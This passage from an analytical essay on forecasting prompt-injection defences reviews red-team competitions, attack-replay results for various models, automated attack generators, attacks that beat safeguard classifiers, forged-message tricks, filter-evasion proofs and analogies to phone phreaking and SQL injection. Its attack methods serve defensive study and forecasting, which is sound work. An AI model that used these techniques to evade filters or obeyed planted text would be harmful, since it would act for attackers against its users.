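The straight line shows that successful attacks kept coming for three weeks, which is bad news for defenders, but it doesn't show that contestants kept finding new weaknesses at the same rate. The organisers removed only exact duplicates, so a contestant could reword a working attack and have it counted again. One template, with small changes, produced 63 of the successful attacks the organisers analysed and worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models. New scenarios also opened partway through, giving contestants new targets for old methods.

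### More capable models were not reliably safer

Dziemian and colleagues compared each model's attack success rate with its score on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. The correlation was r = −0.31, so more capable models tended to be slightly harder to hijack. Capability accounted for only about a tenth of the variation between models (r² ≈ 0.1).

The p-value was 0.3, meaning that if capability and security were unrelated, a correlation at least this strong would appear about 30% of the time. This doesn't prove they are unrelated, because with only 13 models a correlation has to be stronger than about 0.55 in either direction to pass the usual test of significance.

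Within the Claude family, the more capable models were harder to hijack. But attacks succeeded 8.5% of the time against Gemini 2.5 Pro and 4.8% of the time against Kimi K2, even though the two had similar science scores. The developer and its training methods seemed to matter more than capability. CAISI, which helped with the analysis, concludes that comparing models' security directly can help customers choose one. As with adversarial examples, a forecaster shouldn't assume that security will improve as fast as general ability.

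### Attacks transfer mostly one way

After the competition, the organisers reran 2,679 successful attacks against every model. The attacks that had broken Claude Opus 4.5 worked 44% to 81% of the time on each of the others. None of the attacks that had broken Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, worked on Opus.

Dziemian and colleagues suggest that an attack can beat strong safety training only by exploiting something basic about how models follow instructions, a weakness that many models share. Simpler tricks are enough for weak models but fail against stronger ones. The evidence from Opus rests on only 44 attacks, although models in the middle of the ranking showed a similar pattern.

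A tester who reuses attacks developed against a weak model will therefore make a strong one look safer than it is. Gray Swan has published 95 attacks on Qwen that worked on none of the closed models. Publishing attacks that fail on the closed models was a sensible precaution, but the developer of one of those models could run them, find an attack success rate close to 0% and learn very little.

### In what sense the rates are an upper bound

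Dziemian and colleagues call their rates an upper bound on how vulnerable agents are within a single turn (one response, which may include several actions). The main reason is that contestants could see the conversation and the action they had to trigger, which real attackers would usually have to guess. The organisers also asked vendors to switch off filters and other safeguards, so a finished product might resist attacks better than the bare model.

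The competition also lowered the rates by usually requiring an attack to hide what the agent had done as well as cause harm. An attacker who steals a file may not care whether the user notices afterwards. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, but only about half of those also met the concealment requirements. For Opus, the figures imply harmful actions in about 2% of attempts, four times the headline rate.

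Many contestants were also inexperienced, and nobody could build an attack over several turns. The rates are thus an upper bound for attackers who know less than the contestants and need to stay hidden. A more skilled attacker, or one who doesn't mind being noticed, could succeed more often.

### More training attacks, but a weaker agent

Developers often run an automated tool to find attacks and then train their model to resist the ones that worked. *PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, November 2026) found that a tool that finds more attacks may not produce a safer agent.

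He and colleagues compared two attack tools, RL-Hammer and PISmith. *PISmith* (2026) had already reported 95% success against GPT-5-nano, on which every static attack failed. They ran both tools against a small model, Qwen3-4B, on 560 practice cases. They then used reinforcement learning to train one copy of the model on each tool's successful attacks, and tested both copies with three attacks that neither copy had seen. The last row gives the result for the most successful of the three.

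| | RL-Hammer | PISmith |
|---|---|---|
| Practice cases broken | 33% | 69% |
| Successful attacks collected | 4,282 | 7,132 |
| Test cases hijacked after training | 11 of 40 | 19 of 40 |

The copy trained on more attacks was easier to hijack than the copy trained on fewer. The table does not show that it was easier to hijack than a copy trained on none.

The test was also small and deliberately hard. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, points out that the researchers chose the 40 cases because simple attacks had already succeeded in them against the unprotected model. The researchers ran four comparisons, using two models and two training methods. PISmith's attacks produced the weaker agent in three, but apart from the result in the table, the differences were only one or two cases, which could easily be luck.

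He and colleagues think the main reason is repetition. Once an attack tool finds a trick that works, it earns its reward by reusing it. Both tools had features meant to encourage variety, but these measured differences in wording. RL-Hammer could satisfy them by changing capital letters or adding irrelevant text. An agent trained on thousands of versions of a few tricks may learn to resist only those tricks.

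To test this, He and colleagues built a tool that earns extra reward for new techniques. It collected even more attacks, 8,299, and the agent trained on them in the same way was hijacked in only 8 of the 40 cases. More attacks are therefore not harmful in themselves, although they don't claim that variety fully explains the result. *AutoPI* (2026) reports the variety of techniques as a separate result, which most earlier work on such attacks did not do. When a developer says it trained an agent against thousands of attacks, the number of different techniques would be more informative than the number of attacks.

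The complete PIPETTE system, which also changes how the agent is trained, comes surprisingly close to meeting the standard in the laboratory question. On the larger model, Qwen3.6-27B, attackers with up to 250 attempts per case succeeded in at most 2 of 40 cases, and the agent completed 93% of ordinary tasks. The standard allows at most 1 successful attack in 40 scenarios, with twice as many attempts.

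However, the model that rewrote the attacks was small, with 4 billion parameters, and had no instructions about how PIPETTE works. Tests of MetaSecAlign show how much stronger a defence can look against a weak attacker. He et al. broke its 8-billion-parameter version in 12.5% of cases, while Nasr et al. had used the same kind of search to break the 70-billion-parameter version in 96%. Nasr et al. used the much stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro to write the attacks and allowed 800 attempts instead of 248. The 8-billion-parameter model may also have been less able to carry out the attacker's task, since the search broke it in only 17.5% of cases even without the defence. PIPETTE's result is promising, but it should change a forecast only a little until skilled people and a stronger attacking model have tried to break PIPETTE.

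## Extrapolate the trend in hijacking success rates

To measure how fast agents are improving, a forecaster needs dated results from the same test, not a single good result such as PIPETTE's. The main source is the system card, which a developer publishes with a new model to report its safety tests. But developers measure different things, as VentureBeat found when it compared four of them in June 2026. Meta, for example, had tested its safeguards on the public AgentDojo tasks, where they cut attack success from 17.6% to 1.75%, rather than testing a model in a realistic product. Anthropic's cards are unusually detailed, so most of the series below describes its Claude models.

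### One test in three versions

Gray Swan keeps collections of strong attacks and replays them against new models. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that rival models failed as much as 92% of the time on the oldest collection. Later Claude models did so well on it that Anthropic stopped reporting it. The replacement uses attacks from public competitions like the Arena. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reports a version with 28 scenarios and 1,130 attacks. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, published on 1 September, reports a larger version with 37 scenarios and 1,804 attacks.

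The percentages are the chance that at least one of the stated number of attempts succeeds.

| Test | Model | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 15 attempts | 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oldest | Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 4.7% | 33.6% | – | 63% |
| 28 scenarios | Opus 4.8 (May 2026) | 0.5% | – | 5.5% | – |
| | Mythos 5 (June 2026) | – | – | 2.6% | – |
| | Sonnet 5 (June 2026) | – | – | 5.9% | – |
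| | Opus 5 (July 2026) | 0.2% | – | 2.0% | – |
| | GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | – | 20.0% | – |
| 37 scenarios | Opus 5 (July 2026) | 0.4% | 3.6% | 4.8% | – |
| | Fable 5.1 (September 2026) | 0.1% | 0.7% | 1.0% | – |
| | Gemini 3.7 Flash | – | – | 9.2% | – |

Gray Swan tested Claude without safeguards specific to hijacking, but it tested other companies' models through their public services, which may have included such safeguards. This difference could only have helped the rivals, so Claude's lead is probably real. But Anthropic helped build the test and decides which results go in its cards. The September card also leaves out models that contestants attacked in the source competitions, which tend to score worse because the attacks were tailored to them.

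Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash did best among the rival models in Anthropic's September comparison, while most others had hijacking success rates between 24% and 53%. OpenAI tests its own models differently. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports low failure rates for attacks through the chat and higher ones for attacks through tools and outside content. OpenAI's next model, GPT-6 Astra, came out two days after the comparison.

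Newer Claude models continue the improvement, with one reversal. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published on 22 September, the model did at least as well as Opus 5 on every hijacking test in the card. But Digital Matters' *Claude Opus 5.5 Prompt Injection* (2026) reports that it got worse at resisting instructions in text that users paste into their own messages. A plausible reason is that nothing in the message marks the pasted text as someone else's.

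Cheaper models are improving too. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands*, describes an improvement for Claude Haiku 5.5 in October. Fable 5.2 followed on 9 November, and its card again has a section on prompt injection. Anyone extending the table should first check which version of the test produced a new figure.

### Why 4.7% did not become 99%

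If each attempt against Opus 4.5 had an independent 4.7% chance of success, 100 attempts would have a 99% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.953^100). The reported figure is 63%, so vulnerability must be uneven across scenarios, as it was in the Arena.

A simple model in which attackers succeed 7.5% of the time in 63% of the scenarios, and never in the rest, fits the figures well.

| Attempts | Reported | Every scenario equally weak | 63% of scenarios weak, the rest safe |
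|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 33.6% | 38% | 34% |
| 100 | 63% | 99% | 63% |

The fit doesn't prove that 37% of scenarios are safe. If attackers had a one in 10,000 chance per attempt in those scenarios, 100 attempts at each would break only about 1% of them, too few to notice in the table. But 10,000 attempts at each would break nearly two thirds.

The same unevenness appeared when Gray Swan's automated attacker targeted Opus 4.6 operating a desktop. VentureBeat reports that the attacker succeeded 17.8% of the time with one attempt but only 78.6% of the time with up to 200.

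Even Opus 5's low rate of 0.2% for a single attempt implies 2,000 expected successes if agents encounter a million such attacks, or 1,500 to 2,500 allowing for rounding. This expected total is the same whether or not the attacks' outcomes are independent, but how far the actual total might fall from it depends on whether they are. An attacker who sends one email to a million similar agents might hijack almost none of them or a great many, because the agents share the same weaknesses. The figure of 2,000 also assumes that the agents have no extra safeguards and that the attacks are as strong as those in Gray Swan's test, which Gray Swan chose because they worked on several models.

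### Three curves through two points

The rate within 15 attempts fell from 5.5% for Opus 4.8 on 28 May to 2.0% for Opus 5 on 24 July, 57 days later. If it falls by a constant fraction each day, then:

> halving time = 57 × ln 2 ÷ ln(5.5 ÷ 2.0) ≈ 39 days

This exponential curve is one of many that pass exactly through both points. A straight line also does, falling by the same number of percentage points each day. So does a levelling-off curve, which falls quickly at first and then flattens towards a floor that could be anything below 2.0%. The table uses an arbitrary floor of 1.5%.

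| Curve | 1 September 2026 | 5 December 2026 | End of 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | −0.4% | −6.2% | −98% |
| Exponential | 1.0% | 0.2% | Less than one in 100 trillion |
| Levelling off at 1.5% | 1.6% | 1.5% | 1.5% |

The straight line predicts an impossible success rate by late August. The other two predict possible rates, at least for a while, but two data points aren't enough to tell which is better. By 2030 their predictions differ by a factor of more than a trillion.

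The 1.0% that Anthropic reported for Fable 5.1 on 1 September matches the exponential curve's prediction only by coincidence, because the test had changed in the meantime. Opus 5 itself scored 4.8% on the new version, and the drop from that score to Fable 5.1's gives a halving time of 17 days.

Other pairs of models on the 28-scenario test show very different trends. From Opus 4.8 to Sonnet 5, the rate rose from 5.5% to 5.9%. From Sonnet 5 to Opus 5, it fell with a halving time of 15 days. From OpenAI's GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol, it fell only from 20.8% to 20.0%. The 39-day halving time therefore describes one pair of models and need not hold for Anthropic's other models or for the industry.

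### Joining results from different tests

A model tested on both versions of a test provides a rough conversion factor. For Opus 5 the factor is 4.8 ÷ 2.0, or 2.4. Mythos 5 and Fable 5 are the same underlying model with different safeguards, and their scores of 2.6% and 6.5% give a factor of 2.5. These factors are close, so Opus 4.8 would probably have scored about 13% on the newer version. But two examples are a weak basis for converting every model's score, and the test's conditions changed as well as its contents.

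Results from the oldest test are harder to compare with later ones, because the apparent ninefold improvement could come entirely from the change of test. Attackers succeeded in 4.7% of single attempts against Opus 4.5 on the oldest test, and in 0.5% against Opus 4.8 on its replacement six months later. But attackers in the Arena also succeeded in only 0.5% of attempts against Opus 4.5.

A longer series exists for agents that operate a desktop. VentureBeat's 78.6% for Opus 4.6 equals 11 scenarios out of 14, and Anthropic's later cards also use 14 scenarios with 200 attempts on each, so the tests were probably the same or nearly so. These are the results without safeguards:

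| Model | Date | Successful attempts | Scenarios broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 17.8% | 11 of 14 |
| Opus 4.8 | May 2026 | 7.14% | 7 of 14 |
| Opus 5 | July 2026 | 0.54% | 1 of 14 |
| Fable 5.1 | September 2026 | 0.07% | 2 of 14 |

The improvement is large, but its pace is uneven, with successive halving times of 85, 15 and 13 days. The last figure is based on two successes in 2,800 attempts (0.07%), and Opus 5 scored 0.18% when Gray Swan retested it for the September card. Using that score instead would lengthen the last halving time from 13 days to 29.

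The choice of measure matters even more. The share of successful attempts fell about 250-fold in seven months, while the number of broken scenarios fell from 11 to 2. The laboratory question counts scenarios, so the slower trend is the relevant one. Fourteen scenarios are also too few to settle that question, because a single broken scenario is one in 14, well above the limit of one in 40.

### What a stronger attacker did to Opus 5

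The coding tests come closest to the conditions of the laboratory question, with 40 scenarios and 200 attempts on each. Gray Swan trains an automated attacker on those scenarios against earlier Claude models, then runs it unchanged against newer ones. In the July card, its success rate fell from 7.03% against Opus 4.8 to 0.56% against Opus 5. By September, Opus 5 looked very different:

| Test of Opus 5 without hijacking safeguards | Successful attempts | Scenarios broken |
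|---|---|---|
| Original attacker, July card | 0.56% | 13 of 40 |
| Original attacker, September card | 2.68% | 27 of 40 |
| Stronger attacker, September card | 90.93% | 40 of 40 |

The first increase probably occurred because Opus 4.8, an older model that is easier to hijack, answered 57% of the requests meant for Opus 5. The September tests included classifiers that look for misuse in cybersecurity and biology and pass suspicious requests to the older model.

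The second increase came after the attacker trained for longer on a more varied set of attacks. Anthropic considers the stronger attacker a useful stress test but an unrealistic threat, because it practises on the same scenarios used in the test. Real attackers seldom know their target so well, but they can buy access to the same agent and practise on similar tasks for as long as they like.

The stronger attacker also changed how the models ranked. It succeeded in 19.47% of attempts against Sonnet 5, an earlier model than Opus 5, and in 56.87% against Fable 5.1. All its successes against Fable 5.1 came when Opus 4.8 answered instead, and none came in the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself. This is encouraging, although the classifiers may have diverted the most dangerous attacks before they reached Fable 5.1. Customers are still exposed to the successful attacks because they use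 the whole system, including the older Opus 4.8.

Anthropic's input scanners, which it calls probes, cut the attacker's success rate against Fable 5.1 to 12.80%, but the attacker still broke 36 of the 40 scenarios. Passing the laboratory question would require losing at most one scenario to attackers with 2.5 times as many attempts.

These results limit what any of the curves can predict. A falling success rate shows that models are improving against a particular set of attacks, but extending the curve assumes that attackers won't adapt. Cloudflare's estimate of how fast its system could leak data failed because it made the same assumption. The curves might give a reasonable guess about the next model's score on an unchanged test, but they are a poor guide to success rates in 2030.

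### Better models or better safeguards?

Browser tests most clearly separate a model's own resistance to hijacking from the effect of its safeguards, because Anthropic tests each model with and without them. However, Anthropic runs these tests itself and includes only its own products.

| Test | Model | Model alone | With safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chrome extension | Opus 4.5 | 8.0% | 1.4% |
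| 129 environments, July 2026 | Opus 4.8 | 31.5% | 0.08% |
| | Mythos 5 | 29.7% | 0% |
| | Opus 5 | 3.70% | 0% |
| 110 environments, September 2026 | Opus 5 | 2.09% | 0% |
| | Fable 5 | 6.04% | 0.09% |
| | Fable 5.1 | 2.64% | 0% |

In the July test, moving from Opus 4.8 to Opus 5 cut the hijacking rate about ninefold. Adding safeguards to Opus 4.8 cut it roughly 400-fold, so the older model with safeguards was better protected than the newer model without them. Safeguards have not always helped this much. Anthropic reports that the earlier set cut Opus 4.5's rate only from 8.0% to 7.6%. On the desktop, safeguards reduced the share of scenarios in which Opus 4.6 was hijacked within 200 attempts from 78.6% to 57.1%.

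The current safeguards, called auto mode, combine the probes with a classifier that blocks dangerous actions. Anthropic expects the two to fail independently because they act at different points. If each missed 5% of attacks independently, 0.25% would get past both. But an attacker working against both would look for attacks that get past both, and if every attack that got past one also got past the other, 5% would get through.

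The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* took its headline from the zero in the July test. Zero successes in 129 independent trials are compatible with a true rate well above zero. The highest rate that would still produce such a result at least 5% of the time is:

> 1 − 0.05^(1/129) ≈ 2.3%

Anthropic made ten attempts in each environment. If all 1,290 attempts were independent, this limit would fall to 0.23%, but attempts in the same environment are too similar to count as independent. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives a similar warning about its alignment tests: "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings".

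The 2.3% limit also applies only to attacks like the ones in the test. For the September version, Anthropic reused attacks it had developed against Opus 4.7, so they were not designed to beat auto mode. *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode* (SnipVote, 2026), a summary of a post by Willison, reports an attack on auto mode in Anthropic's coding tool that worked 80% of the time. Both results can be correct, because the first covers many reused attacks on a browser and the second covers a single attack aimed at a coding agent's safeguards. The 80% figure is more informative for a forecast about adaptive attackers, although we can't tell from one reported attack how many others exist.

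### What real attacks can add

Incidents should in principle be the best check on laboratory results, because real attackers choose their own methods and targets. But the number of recorded incidents depends not only on how well agents resist hijacking, but also on how many attacks they encounter and how many successful attacks people notice and report.

Suppose agents encounter a million attacks in one year and 0.5% succeed, which makes 5,000 hijackings. The next year, agents are more popular and encounter five million attacks, but only 0.2% succeed, which makes 10,000 hijackings. If investigators record one in a thousand, the public count rises from five to ten. The success rate has fallen by 60%, but someone following the news would conclude that agents had become easier to hijack.

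Conversely, a low count can understate how vulnerable products are. In June 2025 the security company Aim Security disclosed EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that let a single email extract a company's data without anyone clicking on anything. Microsoft fixed the flaw and said that no customers had been affected. This counts as zero victims in an incident database, even though a widely used product was open to hijacking until outsiders found the flaw.

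Incident counts are therefore more useful for judging level 4 (whether losses are small enough to ignore) than for judging whether a defence can withstand adaptive attack. Even for level 4, a forecaster would need to know how many agents are in use and what they have permission to do. If successful attacks become half as common while the average agent gains access to payments as well as email, total losses could still rise.

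## Test the claim that hijacking can never be prevented

Some experts believe attack success rates will never reach zero and stay there, however fast they fall. In December 2025 OpenAI wrote that prompt injection was "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'", although it expected to keep reducing the risk. On 31 July 2026 the security expert Bruce Schneier discussed Opus 5's improvement over Opus 4.8 in *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*. He wrote that "preventing prompt injection is impossible in the general case", but that blocking it in specific cases was getting much better.

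OpenAI gives no proof, only a comparison with online scams. The Decoder's *OpenAI admits prompt injection may never be fully solved* calls the comparison misleading, because scams exploit human weaknesses such as inattention, while hijacking exploits a technical flaw. If that is right, hijacking is more likely to be preventable someday, since engineers can redesign a model but not a person. Schneier linked to a paper to support his claim, so the claim depends on what such papers prove.

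### Four claims that sound alike

People who call prevention impossible may mean any of these:

1. No perfect detector exists, so some hostile text will always get past a filter.
2. No language model can be perfectly resistant, so some text will always make it obey.
3. No useful agent can be safe, even with other software restricting what it does.
4. Nobody can make the harm small.

Each claim can be true while the next is false. In OpenAI's resignation letter example, a filter might miss the attacker's email, but the model might still ignore it. If the model obeyed, other software could hold the letter until the user approved it. If the letter went out anyway, the user could phone the chief executive and explain.

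### What Fred Cohen proved about viruses

In 1984 Fred Cohen, a graduate student at the University of Southern California, proved that no program can detect every computer virus without ever making a mistake. Suppose someone claims to have a perfect detector, which examines any program and correctly reports whether it will spread. An attacker can then write a program that does this:

1. Run the detector on this program's own code.
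2. If the detector reports a virus, stop.
3. If the detector reports a harmless program, spread.

Either report is wrong, so the perfect detector cannot exist.

Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953, is more general. It covers any question about what programs do when they run, such as "Does it ever send an email?", if the answer is yes for some programs and no for others. No program can answer such a question correctly for every program.

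Defenders can avoid this limit by accepting some mistakes. Rust's compiler rejects some safe programs, and an app store can reject any app its reviewers doubt. Antivirus software misses some new viruses until its makers add them to its records. These defenses are consistent with Cohen's proof, and together they helped make malware a minor worry for most phone owners. Anyone who concluded from his proof that people would have to stop sharing software would have been badly wrong.

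Cohen's argument doesn't strictly apply to an agent that stops after a limited number of steps. A detector could run a copy of the agent on each email, with the same settings and a simulated inbox, and see what it did. Cohen's trick wouldn't work against this detector, because the agent would run out of steps before the detector finished. But checking an email would take at least as much computation as letting the agent handle it.

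### Filters that are cheaper than the model

In 2025 cryptographers showed that if a filter runs much faster than the model it protects, an attacker can disguise a harmful request so that the filter can't distinguish it from an innocent one. The result relies on standard cryptographic assumptions. The attacker can hide the request in a time-lock puzzle, which takes a known amount of computation to solve, and make the puzzle too long for the filter to solve but not for the model.

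The assumption about speed is realistic, since providers want filters to add little cost. But the result is about jailbreaks, in which the user wants the model to solve the puzzle. To be hijacked this way, an agent would have to find a puzzle in a stranger's email, solve it and then follow the hidden message. The result is good evidence that no low-cost filter is perfect, but it doesn't show that every model would follow the message. It also doesn't apply to a program that ignores the text and only checks whether a payment is going to an approved supplier.

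In *The Defense Trilemma*, Bhatt, Munshi and colleagues (2026) studied a defence that rewrites each prompt before the model reads it. They proved that it can't at once give similar prompts similar rewrites, leave safe prompts unchanged, and make every result safe. Suppose each prompt has a danger score, and only prompts that score below 0.5 are safe. The defence leaves prompts that score 0.49, 0.499 and 0.4999 unchanged. Since it gives similar prompts similar rewrites, it must also leave some prompt that scores exactly 0.5 unchanged, and that prompt is unsafe.

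The proof is computer-checked, but a single borderline prompt getting through is not much of a danger. Under stronger assumptions about how steeply the danger rises, a whole region of unsafe prompts gets through. This applies no matter who wrote the prompt, so it covers hijacking as well as misuse. However, a defence can avoid the problem by rejecting suspicious prompts instead of rewriting them. Bhatt and colleagues also say their result does not cover training, architectural changes or filters on the model's output.

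### Can training remove the weakness?

Wolf and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, studied behaviour that training makes rare without removing it. They treat a model as a mixture of a well-behaved part and a badly behaved part, with the bad part making up a share α. Each sentence of a hostile prompt raises the odds that the bad part will produce the answer, much as each suspicious word raises the odds in a spam filter. After n such sentences, the share of good answers is below:

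> 1 / (1 + e^(βn − ln(1/α)))

Here β measures how strongly each sentence favours the bad part. The share of good answers falls below half once n exceeds ln(1/α)/β. If β is 0.5, this takes 14 sentences when α is one in a thousand and 28 when α is one in a million. In this example, training that makes the bad part a thousand times smaller only doubles the prompt length an attacker needs.

The result depends on the model being such a mixture. If a model misbehaved at random once in a million answers, whatever the prompt, no prompt could make misbehavior more likely. The result also assumes fixed weights, and the conference slides suggest that methods such as adjusting the model's internal activity might help. The theorem is mainly about misuse, because the attacker writes the whole prompt. In hijacking, the input also includes the developer's rules and the user's request, and the theorem doesn't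 show that planted text can always outweigh them.

Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, address hijacking directly. They consider models that process trusted and untrusted text together, and ask how well anyone could tell the two apart from the model's internal activity. If both are equally common, the lowest possible error rate is:

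> ½ × (1 − D)

D is 1 if trusted and untrusted text never produce the same activity, and 0 if their activity follows the same pattern. With D at 0.98, even the best classifier would be wrong 1% of the time. The researchers found that a small Llama model partly separated the two kinds of text, but less so near the output than in earlier layers.

The paper then defines a security property that requires decisions, such as whether to use a tool, to depend only on the meaning of untrusted text, not on its wording or encoding. An attacker can express the same meaning in endless ways, but training covers only a finite number of them, so good results in training can't guarantee that the property holds for every wording.

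Pant and colleagues conclude that perfect prevention is impossible in such models, but their proof shows only that training can't guarantee it. Someone who learned addition from a few hundred examples may have learned the correct rule, even though nothing guarantees they will get the next sum right. The property in the proof also differs from resistance to hijacking, since an agent that obeyed every planted instruction, however worded, would have it perfectly. The result is a strong reason to distrust a promise of perfect security based on training alone, but it doesn't provide an estimate of how often attacks will succeed.

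### Claims an agent can't check

*AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian, 2026) comes closest to arguing that no useful agent can be safe. Suppose someone emails an agent to ask for a travel refund and says the department head has approved it. If the agent can't check the approval, a false claim looks the same as a true one, so the agent must be equally likely to pay in both cases.

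Suppose 1,000 such emails arrive and 10 are forged. An agent that pays 90% of the time pays about nine forged requests and refuses 99 genuine ones. If it pays 10% of the time, it pays about one forged request but refuses 891 genuine ones. Better training can't remove this trade-off, because the agent doesn't have the information it needs to tell forged requests from genuine ones.

An agent could check whether a request was approved by looking in the company's records or asking the user. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian accept that their theorem doesn't show that indistinguishable cases will always exist, though they expect more of them as agents become more autonomous. A digital signature or a check with the user can verify some claims, but an attacker can look for others that nobody can check in time.

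In their experiment, an automated attacker wrote emails to make an assistant running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 send messages that its user hadn't authorised. The attacker could revise each email up to 15 times, in three separate runs, and it succeeded in 96.7% of 150 scenarios. Ordinary emails claiming authority had succeeded in only 0.67%. The most common trick was to forge an earlier message from the user. This is a serious weakness, but software with access to the user's real messages could detect many of these forgeries, so the 96.7% doesn't measure how many claims are impossible to check.

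A forged refund request, like a false invoice in phishing, would still work even if engineers separated instructions from data perfectly. According to *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), such separation would stop many attacks, but false data could still corrupt what an agent does with its tools.

### Was Schneier's reader right?

A reader of Schneier's blog replied that the linked paper was about jailbreaks, not planted text, and that other architectures seemed possible. The description fits several papers, including Vassilev's *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (2025), which considers attacks through the main prompt of a chatbot or agent. Vassilev works at the US standards agency NIST, which announced in June 2026 that he had proved that no finite set of guardrails is robust against all hostile prompts.

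The proof adapts a theorem by the logician Kurt Gödel, who showed that a consistent set of mathematical rules can't prove every truth about numbers. In Vassilev's version, the unprovable truth is that every program able to produce a particular forbidden prompt is longer than some number of bits. That describes how far the prompt can be compressed, not whether a guardrail blocks it. The theorem would apply even to a guardrail that blocked every prompt and so let no attack through. The proof therefore doesn't show that hijacking can never be prevented.

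The claim that hijacking can never be prevented may still be true for the practical reasons Vassilev gives. Language is ambiguous, and nobody can test every prompt that a modern model accepts. He advises continuing to search for new attacks until finding one costs more than attackers can afford. That would contain hijacking, much as filters contained spam by making it unprofitable to send.

The reader's objection about jailbreaks therefore applies to Vassilev, to Wolf and colleagues, and to the cryptographers, but not to Pant and colleagues or Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian, who do consider planted text. The point about other architectures is stronger, because Pant and colleagues exclude systems in which software outside the model decides whether to use a tool. The British cyber agency's comparison with SQL injection also concerns models that treat everything as one stream of tokens.

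Schneier's other writing is also less absolute. In *LLMs' Data-Control Path Insecurity* (2024), he expected that a researcher would someday separate data from control. In January 2026, he and Barath Raghavan wrote in *Why AI Keeps Falling for Prompt Injection Attacks* that general safeguards were impossible "with today's LLMs". They said they "honestly don't know" whether a model that handles commands and untrusted text together could ever be immune. His July statement is best read as a claim about current designs.

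### From "impossible" to a probability

A forecaster can test any impossibility claim with these questions:

- Does it rule out a guarantee or a low success rate? The laboratory question allows attackers to break one scenario in 40, so an agent can pass without a guarantee.
- Who writes the hostile text? If it is the user, the result supports a claim about hijacking only by analogy.
- Does it cover a filter, a model, or the whole agent with the software around it?
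- What is the cheapest way to break one of its assumptions? A developer might reject doubtful input, check claims against records or ask the user.
- Would customers accept the cost?

The answers feed into a rough calculation:

> chance of "never" = chance that the argument is right about some type of agent × chance that every useful, affordable agent stays of that type × chance that the remaining weakness is bad enough to fail the level

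For level 1, a forecaster might be 90% confident in the argument that a model can't be perfectly resistant if it reads trusted and untrusted text together. They might see a 40% chance that every useful agent will keep relying on such a model's judgement to prevent harmful actions. If so, they might see a 50% chance that attackers with 500 attempts per scenario will always break more than one scenario in 40. The product is 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.5, or 18%.

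The other levels need further judgements:

| Level | Chance of "never" | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Defence withstands adaptive attack at acceptable cost | 18% | The calculation above |
| 2. Default in new products | 26% | If a defence exists, a 10% chance that it never becomes standard |
| 3. Installed base covered | 34% | If it becomes standard, a 10% chance that older systems never get it |
| 4. Losses too small to change behaviour | 20% | The proofs don't address losses; spam reached this level without a perfect filter, but phishing has not |

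The chance that the claim is true can't fall from level 1 to level 3, because levels 2 and 3 each require the level before. Level 4 is separate, as side channels showed.

These figures are judgements, and the 40% matters most because it is the least certain. Raising it to 80% would double the level 1 figure to 36%, while lowering it to 10% would cut that figure to about 5%. The figures are for the long run. The 16% chance of a workable defence within five years already accounts for the possibility that hijacking can never be prevented.

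## Judge whether an architectural change is available and affordable

The least certain number in the estimate for "never" was the 40% chance that every useful agent will keep relying on a model's judgement to prevent harmful actions. That chance depends on whether engineers can build useful agents that don't rely on that judgement, and on whether anyone will pay for them. Telephone companies and website developers once faced a similar choice, because their systems also treated outsiders' data as commands.

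### Two redesigns that worked

In the 1960s, American telephone exchanges controlled long-distance calls with tones sent on the same line as the callers' voices. A 2,600-hertz tone signaled to the exchange at the far end that the line was free. A caller could dial a toll-free number, play this tone into the phone and then play the tones for another number. The far exchange connected the new call, while the billing equipment still recorded the toll-free call.

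AT&T monitored calls for suspicious tones and helped prosecute some of the callers, but anyone who escaped detection could still call for free. From 1976 the company sent its signals over separate data links, which sounds from a caller's phone could not reach. Most of its long-distance network worked this way by about 1985. The new links also connected calls faster and kept voice lines free until someone answered, so AT&T benefited directly from its investment. The redesign did not stop every kind of abuse, because exchanges tend to accept whatever arrives on the signalling links. People who gain access to those links have since tracked phones and intercepted text messages.

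A website open to SQL injection might look up a customer's orders like this:

```
db.execute("SELECT * FROM orders WHERE customer = '" + name + "'")
```

The single quotation marks tell the database where the name begins and ends. A customer called O'Brien breaks the query by accident, because the apostrophe ends the name early and the database tries to read the rest as part of the command. An attacker does this on purpose. The safe version is a parameterised query:

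```
db.execute("SELECT * FROM orders WHERE customer = ?", [name])
```

Because the name now arrives separately, the database searches for a customer called O'Brien, and anything an attacker types is just an odd name.

Parameterised queries already existed when *Phrack* described SQL injection in 1998, but they took until about 2015 to become the usual default. SQL injection still occurs because developers can still build queries by joining strings. Such a query gives the right answer for most inputs, so a careless developer may never see it fail. The database can't reject it because it looks like any other query when it arrives. Parameters can also stand only for values, so developers who want visitors to choose a table or a sort order often go back to joining strings.

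AT&T's fix required new equipment across the country and took about nine years, while parameterised queries cost almost nothing and took 17 years. Two cases are weak evidence, but they suggest that a remedy's cost may matter less than whether one organisation can apply it everywhere and benefit from doing so.

### Does the comparison with SQL injection hold?

David C argued in December 2025 that a language model has no enforced boundary between instructions and data. If an applicant hides an instruction in a CV, a recruiter's model may follow it. Training or special markers only add the idea of "data" to a technology that doesn't inherently have it.

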